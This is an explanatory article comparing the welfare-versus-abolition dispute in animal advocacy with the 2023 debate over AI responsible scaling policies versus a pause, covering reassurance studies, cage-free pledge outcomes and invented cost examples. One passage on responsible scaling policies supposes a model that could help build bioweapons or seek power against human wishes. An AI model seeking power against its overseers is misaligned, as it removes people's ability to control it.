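# Welfare reform versus abolition in animal advocacy as a comparison for AI scaling policies versus a pause

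## The two disputes and how they came to be compared

Animal advocates have disagreed for decades about whether to ask for better treatment of farmed animals or only for an end to their use. In 2023 a similar disagreement arose among people who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Some wanted AI companies to commit to safety rules while building more powerful systems, and others wanted the companies to stop building them. A few writers on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with limited money and time, knew animal advocacy well and drew on its disputes to think about AI.

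### Welfare reform, abolition and new welfarism

A welfare reform makes the use of animals less painful without ending it. The usual example is a cage-free egg policy, in which a supermarket or restaurant chain promises to buy eggs only from farms that do not keep hens in cages. Abolitionists hold that all human use of animals should end and that advocates should not ask for less, so they demand an end to egg farming. This strict definition follows Gary Francione, a professor of law at Rutgers University. Francione grants in *Abolitionist Animal Rights/Abolitionist Veganism* (2013) that people who want to end only some uses of animals, or only the worst abuses, are also called abolitionists.

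Classical welfarists think people may use animals as long as they treat them humanely. Faunalytics' *Abolitionism And Welfarism*, a summary from a research group that serves animal advocates, says that welfarists object to unnecessary pain, not to animals' status as property. Francione objects to the status itself. Every human has a right not to be property, whatever their abilities, and Francione argues that people can deny sentient animals the same right only by declaring that animals have no moral value. If so, no improvement in a hen's housing makes it acceptable to farm her, and advocates should not campaign for such improvements.

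Many animal rights groups fit neither description, because they want animal farming to end and campaign for cage-free eggs as a step towards that. Francione named this position new welfarism in the 1990s as a criticism, since he believes such reforms make people more comfortable with exploiting animals. In *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”* (2018), on his website Abolitionist Approach, he applies the term even to an advocate who never promotes cage-free eggs but respects those who do because she thinks they sincerely want all egg consumption to end.

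### Responsible scaling policies and a pause

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's written rule tying further AI development to tests for dangerous capabilities and to safeguards. Holden Karnofsky helped devise the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing organisation METR. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he described an RSP as a set of if-then statements. For example, if a model can help a random person make a bioweapon, the company will try to ensure that users cannot easily get round the model's safeguards. If a model can do AI research on its own, the company must be able to make a strong public case that it has contained the risk of the model seeking power against human wishes. A company that cannot meet its own standard should halt development and deployment as needed until it can.

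An RSP therefore contains a conditional pause, which begins only if a test shows a specified danger. According to Karnofsky, METR's original materials included a deliberate exception that let a company continue if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable models and equally poor protections, as long as it was open about what was happening. He says that neither he nor METR intended the main purpose to be a halt by one company alone.

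A full pause would halt the development of more powerful AI systems, globally in most proposals, until continuing is shown to be safe. In 2023, people used the word to mean several different things. That spring, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and thousands signed it. In the EA Forum's debate on pausing that September, some participants wanted to pause only just before AI became dangerous, so that researchers would have the most advanced safe systems to study. David Manheim proposed a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with a pause until governments had set it up. Others wanted a total stop.

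RSPs had influential backers by October 2023. Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for them in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed there that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and had a financial interest through her in Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk, partly because they made a pause more likely if a company could not implement its safeguards quickly enough. He did not consider them a substitute for regulation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) as the concrete first step that pause advocacy lacked.

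Small new groups such as PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety were on the other side, along with a few well-known individuals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI. They had considerable public support, at least in the United States. In the week after the open letter, the polling firm YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and found 51 percent support.

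Abolitionists and classical welfarists disagree about whether using animals is wrong in itself, but many supporters of RSPs and of a pause have no such disagreement about AI. Karnofsky wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause at once if it were up to him, and he presented RSPs as a compromise with people who thought otherwise. He differed from pause campaigners mainly about what was feasible and whether a partial pause would do more good than harm. A pause would also allow development to resume once it is safe, whereas abolitionists recognise no standard of care that would let egg farming resume.

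It is less certain how many supporters of RSPs shared Karnofsky's preference. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who called for an immediate stop in a combative Forum post that October, said they kept meeting people who reasoned that a stop would be best but was infeasible, so one should advocate what is feasible and sound moderate enough to get a hearing. They called this lying. One reader replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 as more achievable without deceiving anyone. Another suggested, as a simpler explanation, that many people at AI companies and Open Philanthropy stayed silent because they did not believe a stop was necessary.

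### Kankyoku's inside and outside game

The first piece of the comparison was a two-part article about animal advocacy, not AI, that Aidan Kankyoku posted on the EA Forum in January 2023. It described a feud in which he had taken part. Around 2016 he was a student and an organiser for Direct Action Everywhere, a group that favoured disruptive protest. A local representative of The Humane League, which presses companies to adopt animal welfare standards, came to speak to his campus club and asked what goal activists should pursue. Kankyoku answered, "Total animal liberation." The answer on her next slide was to reduce the most suffering for the most animals. He privately thought she was a sellout, and he supposes she thought he was naive. For the next few years they organised volunteers in the same metropolitan area and avoided each other.

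Kankyoku came to think that "welfarism versus abolitionism" misdescribed the dispute. The people he knew at The Humane League were vegans who wanted to end violence against animals as much as he did. No one in Direct Action Everywhere had a plan to make the world vegan overnight, so in practice everyone was working toward incremental change. He replaced those labels with two terms from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements. The inside game means working through an institution's own channels, and the outside game means putting pressure on it from outside.

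He describes three steps by which the two can work together. Insiders first spend years gaining positions of influence, usually by pushing for modest reforms. Outsiders then provoke a crisis in which ignoring their radical demands would hurt the institution more than responding to them. Theorists of social movements call this the "moment of the whirlwind". The insiders, whom the decision-makers already know and trust, use that moment to get the institution to accept the movement's full demands and carry them out.

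He illustrates this with an invented example set in Los Angeles. Humane LA befriends council members and helps them start a small programme in public hospitals that makes meatless meals the default. Meanwhile, Angelenos for Abolition recruits hundreds of people for colourful protests and eventually builds a fortified camp in the road outside City Hall, demanding an animal bill of rights. Alarmed officials ask Humane LA to send the protesters home. Humane LA replies that it does not control them, but thinks they might settle for meat-free purchasing across the entire city budget. The city is now considering far more than the hospital programme but much less than a bill of rights, so the outcome falls short of the "full demands" in Kankyoku's third step. Because the example is invented, it is not evidence that events tend to go this way.

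The account also explains why each side finds the other's demands so irritating. Insiders who publicized radical demands would lose their access, while outsiders who made modest ones would attract no attention and leave public norms unchanged, so each side asks for what its role requires. Kankyoku admits that real groups do not keep to one role. The Humane League has protested, and Direct Action Everywhere has used legislation to win bans on fur in Berkeley, San Francisco and then all of California.

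One reader also pointed out that being an insider depends more on tactics than on demands. A group that sends undercover investigators into farms will struggle to be an insider however little it asks for, while some vegan organisations get on well with companies because they never confront them. Kankyoku conceded that he might have conflated "outside" with "radical". A group can make radical demands without using radical tactics, and vice versa. Another reader doubted that all campaigners shared the goal of abolition, since some do not believe it is achievable. Francione goes further in *A Movement That Moves Backward*, arguing that the animal movement has abandoned abolition and now accepts killing animals as long as people do it "compassionately".

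### Harris and Elmore carry it over to AI

In August 2023, Jamie Harris, who had researched the histories of several social movements, proposed that people worried about AI adopt a tactic used by animal advocates, the corporate campaign, which combines sustained negotiation with public pressure to make one company adopt a stated policy. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy counted about 3,000 corporate policies that animal advocates had won this way in ten years. Harris attributed such successes partly to a division of labour, in which "good cop" organisations such as Compassion in World Farming work closely with the industry and "bad cop" organisations such as The Humane League apply pressure.

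He thought AI safety was strong only at the research end, where bodies such as GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, supplied credible experts. PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety had begun to protest, but on a tiny scale. One of the Campaign's British petitions had 38 signatures, while a petition from The Humane League UK had 374,791. He wanted a nonprofit to fill the gap between research and protest. It would have permanent paid staff and target particular companies, starting with friendly meetings and turning to bad publicity if those failed. He suggested that AI safety groups could use their money to pay experienced animal campaigners for their time and skills.

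Harris left largely open what such a nonprofit should demand. Tyler Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore the same idea, objected that giving in might cost an AI company far more than it costs a company that buys eggs. Johnston nevertheless went on to campaign against AI companies, including the smaller firm Cognition.

Holly Elmore, a former animal advocate, published her argument in September 2023 as part of the Forum's debate on pausing. She drew two spectra from inside to outside game, one for animal advocacy and one for AI. In her view, animal advocates were spread fairly evenly along theirs, while effective altruists working on AI were concentrated near the inside end, in technical research, jobs at AI companies and quiet policy work. She thought this was because most people had until recently dismissed the danger of AI as science fiction,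 which left no public to appeal to. ChatGPT had changed that, she argued, but almost no one was yet working on the outside half of the spectrum.

Several people had told Elmore that they would rather create "a Humane League for AI" and campaign for corporate reforms than take up the public advocacy she proposed. Elmore answered that The Humane League holds protests and works alongside groups like Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a farm at night, remove some animals and film the rest. She argued that companies make voluntary commitments when these look better than the alternative, and that AI companies had little reason to make any while nobody was pressing them. With enough outside pressure, they might beg ARC to evaluate their models, whereas ARC had been worrying about whether they would grant it access.

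She herself demanded a global and indefinite moratorium on frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, until it was safe to proceed. She hoped this demand would also make other safety measures look moderate. That would be an example of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower the support or success of its moderate groups.

The distinction between inside and outside game came up again in October, when Leahy and Gabe attacked RSPs. Max Carpendale, who noted that his expertise was in animal advocacy and not AI safety, replied that their rule against tactical moderation would forbid the inside game altogether, and that other social movements would have made no progress under it. Another commenter objected that AI was different because everyone's survival was at stake. Carpendale did not think the size of the stakes changed the question, but he conceded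 that very wide public agreement would favour an uncompromising demand.

### What the comparison matches with what

The table gives the full comparison. Its last column shows which parallels these writers drew and which readers have to draw themselves.

| | Animal advocacy | AI | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Food companies | Companies building frontier models | Harris and Elmore |
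| Modest demand | A cage-free egg policy | A responsible scaling policy | Reconstruction |
| Full demand | An end to all use of animals | A global pause until it is safe to go on | Implied by Elmore's spectra |
| Typical groups, modest demand | The Humane League | ARC, METR | Reconstruction |
| Typical groups, full demand | Direct Action Everywhere | PauseAI | Harris |

None of the 2023 posts matches RSPs with cage-free policies, although much of the comparison's interest depends on that match. Kankyoku does not discuss AI, Harris compares kinds of organisation, and Elmore compares tactics and roles without naming RSPs. Karnofsky came nearest to it in his 80,000 Hours interview. He recalled that when Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, many advocates were staging protests with fake blood, handing out vegan leaflets and probably hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. The foundation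 hired Bollard and funded campaigns that asked companies for cage-free pledges, which Karnofsky considers its most successful programme. He recommended a "similar but not identical model for AI", in which people would work out cheap measures that make AI safer and press companies to adopt them. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, also posted the passage on the EA Forum. Karnofsky had discussed RSPs at length earlier in the interview but did not describe them as the counterpart of a cage-free pledge.

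If one makes that match, the supporter of RSPs who would prefer a pause corresponds to Francione's new welfarist, not to the classical welfarist who sees nothing wrong with eating eggs. The two disputes also share some vocabulary. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore responded with the single word "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Kankyoku had judged The Humane League's representative the same way, and later regretted it.

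The writers describe The Humane League differently. Kankyoku treats it as the model of an inside-game group, Harris places it in the confrontational middle that AI safety lacked, and Elmore cites its protests in reply to people who hoped to copy it without protesting. The writers also shared a welfarist starting point that not all animal advocates would accept. *A case for abolition*, another EA Forum post, describes animal advocacy within effective altruism as uniformly welfarist in thinking and approach.

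## Whether reform entrenches what it reforms

Francione's moral argument against welfare reform is that if using animals is wrong, advocates should not campaign for gentler use, whatever the results. His practical argument is that reforms do not lead to abolition and help to keep animal farming going. Evidence can count against only the practical argument, which is similar to a prediction that critics of RSPs have made about AI.

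### Francione's practical argument

The argument starts from the legal status of animals. In *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism*, Francione (1997) borrows the philosopher Henry Shue's idea of a basic right, one that a person must have to enjoy any other right. Physical security is an example, since other rights are of little use to someone whom anyone may kill. An animal's owner may kill it for food, so Francione concludes that any lesser rights the law gives animals exist in name only.

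In his 2013 essay on Abolitionist Approach, Francione adds that protecting animals costs money, and that people generally pay for it only when they benefit, nearly always economically. Most reforms therefore cost the industry little. Better housing, for example, may cost a farmer more but reduce veterinary bills. When a reform does raise production costs, Francione thinks the increase is rarely large enough to make people buy less.

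Francione also believes reforms make the public feel better about using animals, which encourages them to carry on. In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer and most of the large American animal groups publicly praised the supermarket chain Whole Foods for a scheme that labelled "higher welfare" products. Francione regards this as promoting "happy exploitation". He similarly objects to campaigns against fur because he thinks they make leather and wool look acceptable.

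Finally, he sees public demand as the main cause of animal farming, and persuading people to become vegan as the main remedy. Campaigns about how farmers house animals don't address demand, so on this view they take time and money away from vegan advocacy.

### Replies from reformers

Robert Garner, a political scientist at the University of Leicester, debated Francione in a book they published together in 2010. Garner defends protectionism, which gives animals a right not to suffer but does not treat their lives as equal in value to human lives. He thinks groups such as the RSPCA and PETA have won worthwhile reforms. In a 2011 commentary posted on Abolitionist Approach, Francione asks whether Garner's right forbids all suffering or only "unacceptable" suffering. A ban on all suffering would end animal farming, since every use of animals causes some distress. Francione thinks a ban on only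 unacceptable suffering would be no different from animal welfare. He also challenges Garner to name a reform that did much more than make animal use more efficient.

That challenge does not answer all of Garner's point. A reform that saves a farmer money can still spare a hen pain, so the low cost of reforms is a reason to doubt that they threaten the industry, not that they help animals. The property argument also does not show that reforms make abolition less likely. If the law protects animals only as far as profitable use allows, reforms alone will not end animal farming, but they may not hinder abolition either. The claim that reforms entrench farming depends on their reassuring people about animal farming and drawing effort away from abolition.

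Many reformers reply that demanding abolition achieves nothing. Francione quotes Henry Spira of Animal Rights International as saying, "If you push for all or nothing, what you get is nothing." Ingrid Newkirk of PETA compared total victory to checkmate, which takes more than one move, and the philosopher Bernard Rollin argued that every social and moral revolution in the United States had been incremental. Kankyoku observed that even Direct Action Everywhere was working towards incremental change. Francione can accept this, because vegan advocacy is also incremental and wins people over one at a time, but he and the reformers disagree about which small steps lead to abolition.

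### Evidence on reassurance

There is some reason to take the reassurance claim seriously. *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms* (Harris, Ladak and Mathur, 2022) mentions research suggesting that regulating the death penalty made American jurors less anxious about imposing it and so encouraged death sentences. It also cites a 2017 survey in which 75 percent of American adults said that the animal products they buy usually come from humanely treated animals. It is unclear whether welfare reforms contributed to that belief.

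Sales figures fit the claim less well. The economist Jayson Lusk studied egg sales in San Francisco and Oakland around the time of Proposition 2, a California ballot measure to ban battery cages. Media coverage of the measure increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs. *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption* (Krystal C, 2016), a post for the advocacy group Mercy For Animals, reports that the coverage left total demand unchanged. On this evidence, Francione was right that the market would not shrink, but it also did not grow, as it might have if news of the reform had made people more comfortable eating eggs.

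Harris and colleagues tested the claim more directly. They randomly assigned 1,520 American adults to read a short article about companies promising to buy only cage-free eggs, about battery cages, or about traffic jams. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported bans on slaughterhouses, on factory farms and on all animal farming, how likely they were to join a protest against factory farming, and how uneasy they felt about the food industry's use of animals. The researchers called the average of these five ratings "animal farming opposition" and predicted that the article on reforms would raise it most.

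| Comparison | Difference in opposition, in points | 95% confidence interval | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reforms against traffic jams | +0.14 | −0.07 to +0.35 | 0.10 |
| Reforms against battery cages | −0.10 | −0.30 to +0.11 | −0.07 |
| Battery cages against traffic jams | +0.23 | +0.03 to +0.44 | 0.17 |

Only the article on battery cages had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Reading about reforms may also have an effect, because the researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations and could easily have missed smaller ones. The confidence interval for the difference between the reform and traffic-jam articles includes a modest rise in opposition, but hardly any of the fall that Francione's argument predicts. When the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, the estimate for reforms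 rose to 0.15 standard deviations, close to the figure for battery cages.

They also tested whether reading about reforms reassured people. People who read about reforms were less inclined than those who read about traffic to believe that farmers treat animals well, which is the opposite of what Francione would expect. The reform readers also supported further welfare reforms more strongly, by 0.19 points. One result fit Francione's view better. Compared with the article on battery cages, the article on reforms may have slightly reduced opposition by strengthening the belief that animals exist for people to eat, although the estimate just missed statistical significance.

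The experiment used one short, neutral article, which is weaker exposure than the years of labels, advertisements and praise from animal groups that Francione has in mind. It also could not show whether reform campaigns take staff and money from vegan advocacy. People's stated opposition to farming can also be shallow. Earlier surveys found that about 40 percent of Americans supported banning slaughterhouses, one of the five items in the experiment. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a study of 700 Americans, found only 7.9 percent support among people who saw arguments for and against a ban.

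### The same charge against RSPs

RSPs drew a similar charge in October 2023. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, the post that called tactical moderation lying, Leahy and Gabe Alfour (2023) argued that RSPs left people with the impression that there was an acceptable way to keep building more powerful models. When they called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. The two believed that many in that community privately agreed with them, and that public support for RSPs concealed this and made it harder for anyone else to speak up. They accused Christiano in particular of silence, and complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's RSP to make a moratorium look extreme.

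Readers of Hubinger's post in defence of RSPs also worried that the policies would be too reassuring. One feared that policymakers would think too highly of policies that mostly promised to work out the details later. Another, Joe Collman, objected that the name "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will. A third worry was that governments might mistake an inadequate RSP for an adequate one, which would be worse than an RSP with obvious defects. Hubinger said he shared this last worry and so wanted more public scrutiny of RSPs.

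Christiano replied to Leahy and Alfour that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. His estimates of the danger were public. Control AI, a group campaigning against RSPs, had rented a truck to circle Parliament Square in London playing a video in which he put the overall chance of doom at 50 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who said he was friendly with many of the people under attack, doubted that they privately thought a stop was necessary. His own rough estimate of the chance of doom was 35 percent, but he thought well-implemented RSPs could bring it below 5 percent if a regulator required them.

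Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He told Leahy and Alfour that if he had a magic button to stop all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 50 years, he would press it. But he did not think people should have to call publicly for a pause. He drew a comparison with climate scientists, who he said helped their cause by saying that climate change was a real risk, while pressure on them to endorse a shrinking economy harmed it.

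His main argument in favour of RSPs was that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for lifting it, so they should press companies to write that condition into their RSPs. Someone who wants a permanent stop could press for conditions that are practically impossible to meet. Some readers answered that development should stop first because nobody yet knew how to turn the condition into a test. If the tests are poor, an RSP could let a company continue into a danger that a full pause would have avoided.

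Karnofsky, who had disclosed ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, addressed the reassurance charge in *We're Not Ready*. He accepted that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, and tried to prevent this by writing that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. If strict regulation had strong political support, he expected people to see the industry's rules as a minimum. If it lacked that support, he thought getting companies to accept any conditional pause would be a major benefit. He also feared that campaigning for a full pause could produce a bad partial one. For example, a temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their hardware and algorithms, and progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended.

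Karnofsky's openness answers the charge of concealment in his own case. It answers the charge of reassurance less well, because a policymaker may hear of a company's RSP without reading Karnofsky's caveats. There seems to be no experiment on policymakers like the one Harris and colleagues ran on the public.

### Whether closeness to companies distorts judgement

Reformers usually have to deal with the people they want to reform, and this may change how they think. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, described this danger from his own experience in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers that October. He wrote that he had minimised warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal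 of shipping the next model. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. He was also recruiting his readers for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI.

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, argued that dealing with companies can also improve a person's judgement. He works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and tries to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. The companies' staff know a great deal about AI, so they notice when he bluffs and find the holes in his arguments, and he expects them to change his mind sometimes. Campaigners for radical restrictions have to win the attention of people who know much less, which in his view rewards confidence and slogans. He agreed that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies and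 that working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement. He also said none of this was a strong reason to think moderates were right about strategy.

Shlegeris and Bengio therefore disagree less than one might expect, since a researcher could follow the advice of both by leaving a company and continuing to argue with its staff from outside. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the good company moderates keep had not stopped them from being wrong. He wrote that people around Open Philanthropy in 2021 had put the median date for AGI at 2050, and he blamed this on the social rewards for sounding reasonable. One reader answered that Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, which a person can pursue without holding moderate beliefs.

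In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), Raymond Douglas puts more weight on money and careers than on anyone's reasoning. Douglas notes that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder in the field, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. Douglas also reports that some people apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a job at a frontier lab, and that junior researchers are cautious about criticising the labs. These are largely one person's impressions, but they are the closest parallel in AI to Francione's complaint that reform draws effort away from abolition.

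The argument about leaving soon became an argument about whether one company should stop alone. In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he still supported a global pause. Alexander wanted to keep open the option of the more careful companies racing ahead and using their lead to make AI safer. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin objected that this was in practice the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggested that a company could stop first, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. Like an RSP, this proposal makes pausing conditional, but it starts with the pause.

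### Whether a smaller risk of extinction is a gain

Someone who sides with the reformers about hens might not do so about AI. Each hen that leaves a cage is better off, whatever happens to the rest. But humanity either survives or it does not, so a reform that fails to prevent extinction seems to achieve nothing. Reformers can reply that cutting the probability of extinction from 20 to 15 percent would be a very large gain. However, if the reform also makes a halt seem unnecessary, it may do more harm than good.

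An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a halt would remove the risk of extinction entirely, and that if development continues, the risk is 20 percent without RSPs and 15 percent with them. If the chance of a halt without RSPs is 40 percent, the total risk without them is 60 percent of 20 percent, or 12 percent. If RSPs reduce the chance of a halt to 30 percent, the total risk with them is 70 percent of 15 percent, or 10.5 percent, so they help. If they reduce it to 10 percent, the total is 13.5 percent, so they do harm. They break even if they reduce it to 20 percent.

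The break-even point depends heavily on how likely a halt was to begin with. These figures keep the same invented risks of 20 and 15 percent:

| Chance of a halt without RSPs | Total risk without RSPs | RSPs do harm if the chance of a halt falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | No such point |
| 25% | 15% | No such point |
| 40% | 12% | 20% |
| 70% | 6% | 60% |

In this example, someone who thinks a halt has at most a 25 percent chance has nothing to lose by supporting RSPs, even if RSPs destroy that chance, but someone who thinks a halt is likely should be much more careful. This matches the disagreement in 2023, when Karnofsky doubted that he could build a big coalition for the pause he wanted, while Leahy and Alfour thought a stop was achievable if its supporters spoke up. Christiano expected RSPs to make a pause more likely, and if he was right, there is no trade-off.

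The size of the reform's benefit matters just as much. If RSPs cut the risk only from 20 to 19 percent, a fall in the chance of a halt from 40 to about 37 percent would cancel the gain. By contrast, a reform that cut the risk from 35 to 5 percent, which are Greenblatt's rough figures, would be worth having even if it ruled out a halt, unless a halt had otherwise been more than 86 percent likely.

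The calculation will not persuade people who object to taking the risk at all. Bengio wrote that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, and Mowshowitz considers it wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone. Their position resembles the moral part of Francione's case, which also does not depend on results.

Even if one accepts the calculation, its inputs are much harder to check than a count of hens. An inspector can visit a barn and see whether the cages have gone, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 percent. Many of the people who estimate that risk work for AI companies, advise them or campaign against them, which could bias their estimates and therefore the result.

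## When companies give in, and whether they keep their promises

In 2023, Harris recommended corporate campaigns to people worried about AI, relying on the results of cage-free campaigns. Those results have looked more mixed since the end of 2025, the deadline most of the companies had set themselves.

### How a campaign runs

Campaigners usually begin with friendly requests. *Corporate Campaigns*, a report on how much advocates should demand, describes how they first approach the companies most likely to agree and may offer technical help. Sometimes this is enough. Harris recalled, without having checked, that The Humane League UK won about 50 commitments in its first year with one member of staff, mostly by asking for something nobody had asked for before. If a company refuses, campaigners threaten its reputation with protests, petitions and bad publicity, which the report calls "a form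 of extortion".

Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) follows one campaign against Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch company that owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American supermarkets. The company had promised to sell only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025. A year before the deadline, it moved the date to 2032 without committing to report its progress. Many of the largest American animal groups then pressured it for a year, including with protests at its headquarters near Amsterdam and Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its shops are. In March 2026 the company agreed to set targets every two years, report annually and put up signs pointing shoppers to cage-free cartons, but it kept the 2032 deadline.

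### Which promises companies kept

The 3,000 or so policies that Harris mentioned cover all kinds of animal welfare. For eggs alone, *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that over 2,700 companies had pledged to go cage-free and over 1,400 of them, about half, had done so.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, reports a much higher success rate because it counts only pledges that have come due. Harris quoted 88 percent for pledges due by the end of 2022. In *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, Sarfas (2025) reported 92 percent for pledges due by the end of 2024. According to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, that figure covers 1,147 companies.

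The 92 percent figure leaves out every pledge due in 2025. It also counts a small restaurant chain the same as a giant supermarket, so, as one reader on the EA Forum pointed out, it would overstate progress if the largest egg buyers were slower to keep their pledges. That was the case in the United States, where supermarkets sell more than half of the eggs. Vox found that Kroger, Publix and Walmart were far behind their goals, while Albertsons, Aldi and others did not publish their progress. Costco and Trader Joe's had mostly kept their pledges.

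Food manufacturers did better. The Humane League reviewed them in 2026 and found that most had kept their cage-free promises. Its press release, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026), lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's among the successes. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed the deadline and removed their policies.

The worst results are in Asia. Advocates there checked ten multinationals that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, and none had confirmed doing so in the region by November 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its commitment, but none in Greater China did. Unilever has said it will drop its global goal of 100 percent cage-free eggs, and Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late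 as 2035 in some countries. The change is possible in parts of Asia, though. Hilton, for example, reports 100 percent cage-free eggs at the hotels it manages in the Philippines.

Despite the broken promises, a much smaller share of hens now live in cages. Bollard and Buckland report that the cage-free share rose in a decade from about 13 to 45 percent in America and from about 50 to 82 percent in Britain. Campaigns against companies were not the only cause, because about a dozen American states also passed cage-free laws. Bollard and Buckland, whose employer funded many of the campaigns, concede that progress at laggards such as Walmart and Kroger may be due mainly to laws that stop them selling eggs from caged hens in seven states.

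### Johnston's cost rule

Johnston, the former Humane League campaigner, proposed as a rule that a company gives in if it expects resisting a campaign to hurt it at least as much as meeting the demand would. The harm from resisting includes lost sales, unhappy staff and partners, and a greater risk of regulation. Johnston based the rule on experience, not statistics, and acknowledged that managers sometimes act simply because they think it is right.

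*Corporate Campaigns* reviews studies in which news of pollution, sweatshops or other misconduct typically cut a company's market value by about 1 to 5 percent, which gives a rough idea of what resisting a campaign can cost. The studies mostly cover widely publicized scandals, so an average campaign probably does less damage.

Suppose a restaurant chain buys 10 million dozen eggs a year. Bollard and Buckland say cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents a dozen more, and this example assumes the chain pays exactly that much extra. The other numbers are invented. Switching would cost the chain $1.9 million a year, or $9.5 million over five years. The chain expects a campaign to use up $1 million of staff time and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the campaign would do $40 million of damage to its brand. Resisting would cost $13 million on average, which is more than switching,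 so the chain concedes. It would hold out if it thought the chance of damage was below about 21 percent.

Now suppose campaigners ask an AI company to delay a new model by three months for more safety tests. These numbers are invented. The delay would lose the company $1 billion in sales and create a 10 percent chance that a rival takes a lasting lead, which would cost the company $50 billion. Conceding would therefore cost $6 billion on average. A campaign with a 30 percent chance of doing $2 billion of damage would cost $600 million on average, so the company refuses, even though the possible damage is 50 times what the restaurant chain faced.

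The $50 billion figure matters most, and nobody knows what it should be. The restaurant chain can look up the price of eggs and knows it will never pay more than a modest premium on one ingredient. An AI company that expects the winner of the race to dominate much of the economy might put the figure at $500 billion or more. This is why Johnston doubted that the cost of conceding had any upper limit in AI. He pointed out that Google had over 90 percent of the search market and still went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing.

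A law that delayed every company by three months would keep rivals from using the delay to get ahead, and most customers would have to wait. If the company's lost sales fell to $400 million as a result, it would rather accept the delay than face the campaign.

| Invented example | Cost of conceding | Expected cost of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant chain switches to cage-free eggs | $9.5 million | $13 million | Concedes |
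| AI company delays alone | $6 billion | $600 million | Holds out |
| AI company delays along with all its rivals | $400 million | $600 million | Concedes |

The law would have to bind every serious rival, including foreign ones. Even a 1 percent chance that one of them evades it and takes the lasting lead would add $500 million to the expected cost of the delay, so the company would again prefer to fight.

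Egg prices show a milder version of the same effect. In 2025 Bollard and Buckland found that the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs at a Target in Chicago cost $4.69, while the cheapest caged eggs cost $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland think supermarkets charge a higher margin on cage-free eggs where they can sell both kinds. A supermarket that stops selling caged eggs when its competitors don't risks losing shoppers who want the cheapest carton, but under a ban no competitor can sell caged eggs to those shoppers.

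Laws can be delayed too. Arizona's governor delayed the state's ban by seven years, and the European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing one. The EU still plans a ban, according to *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (Harvey, 2026).

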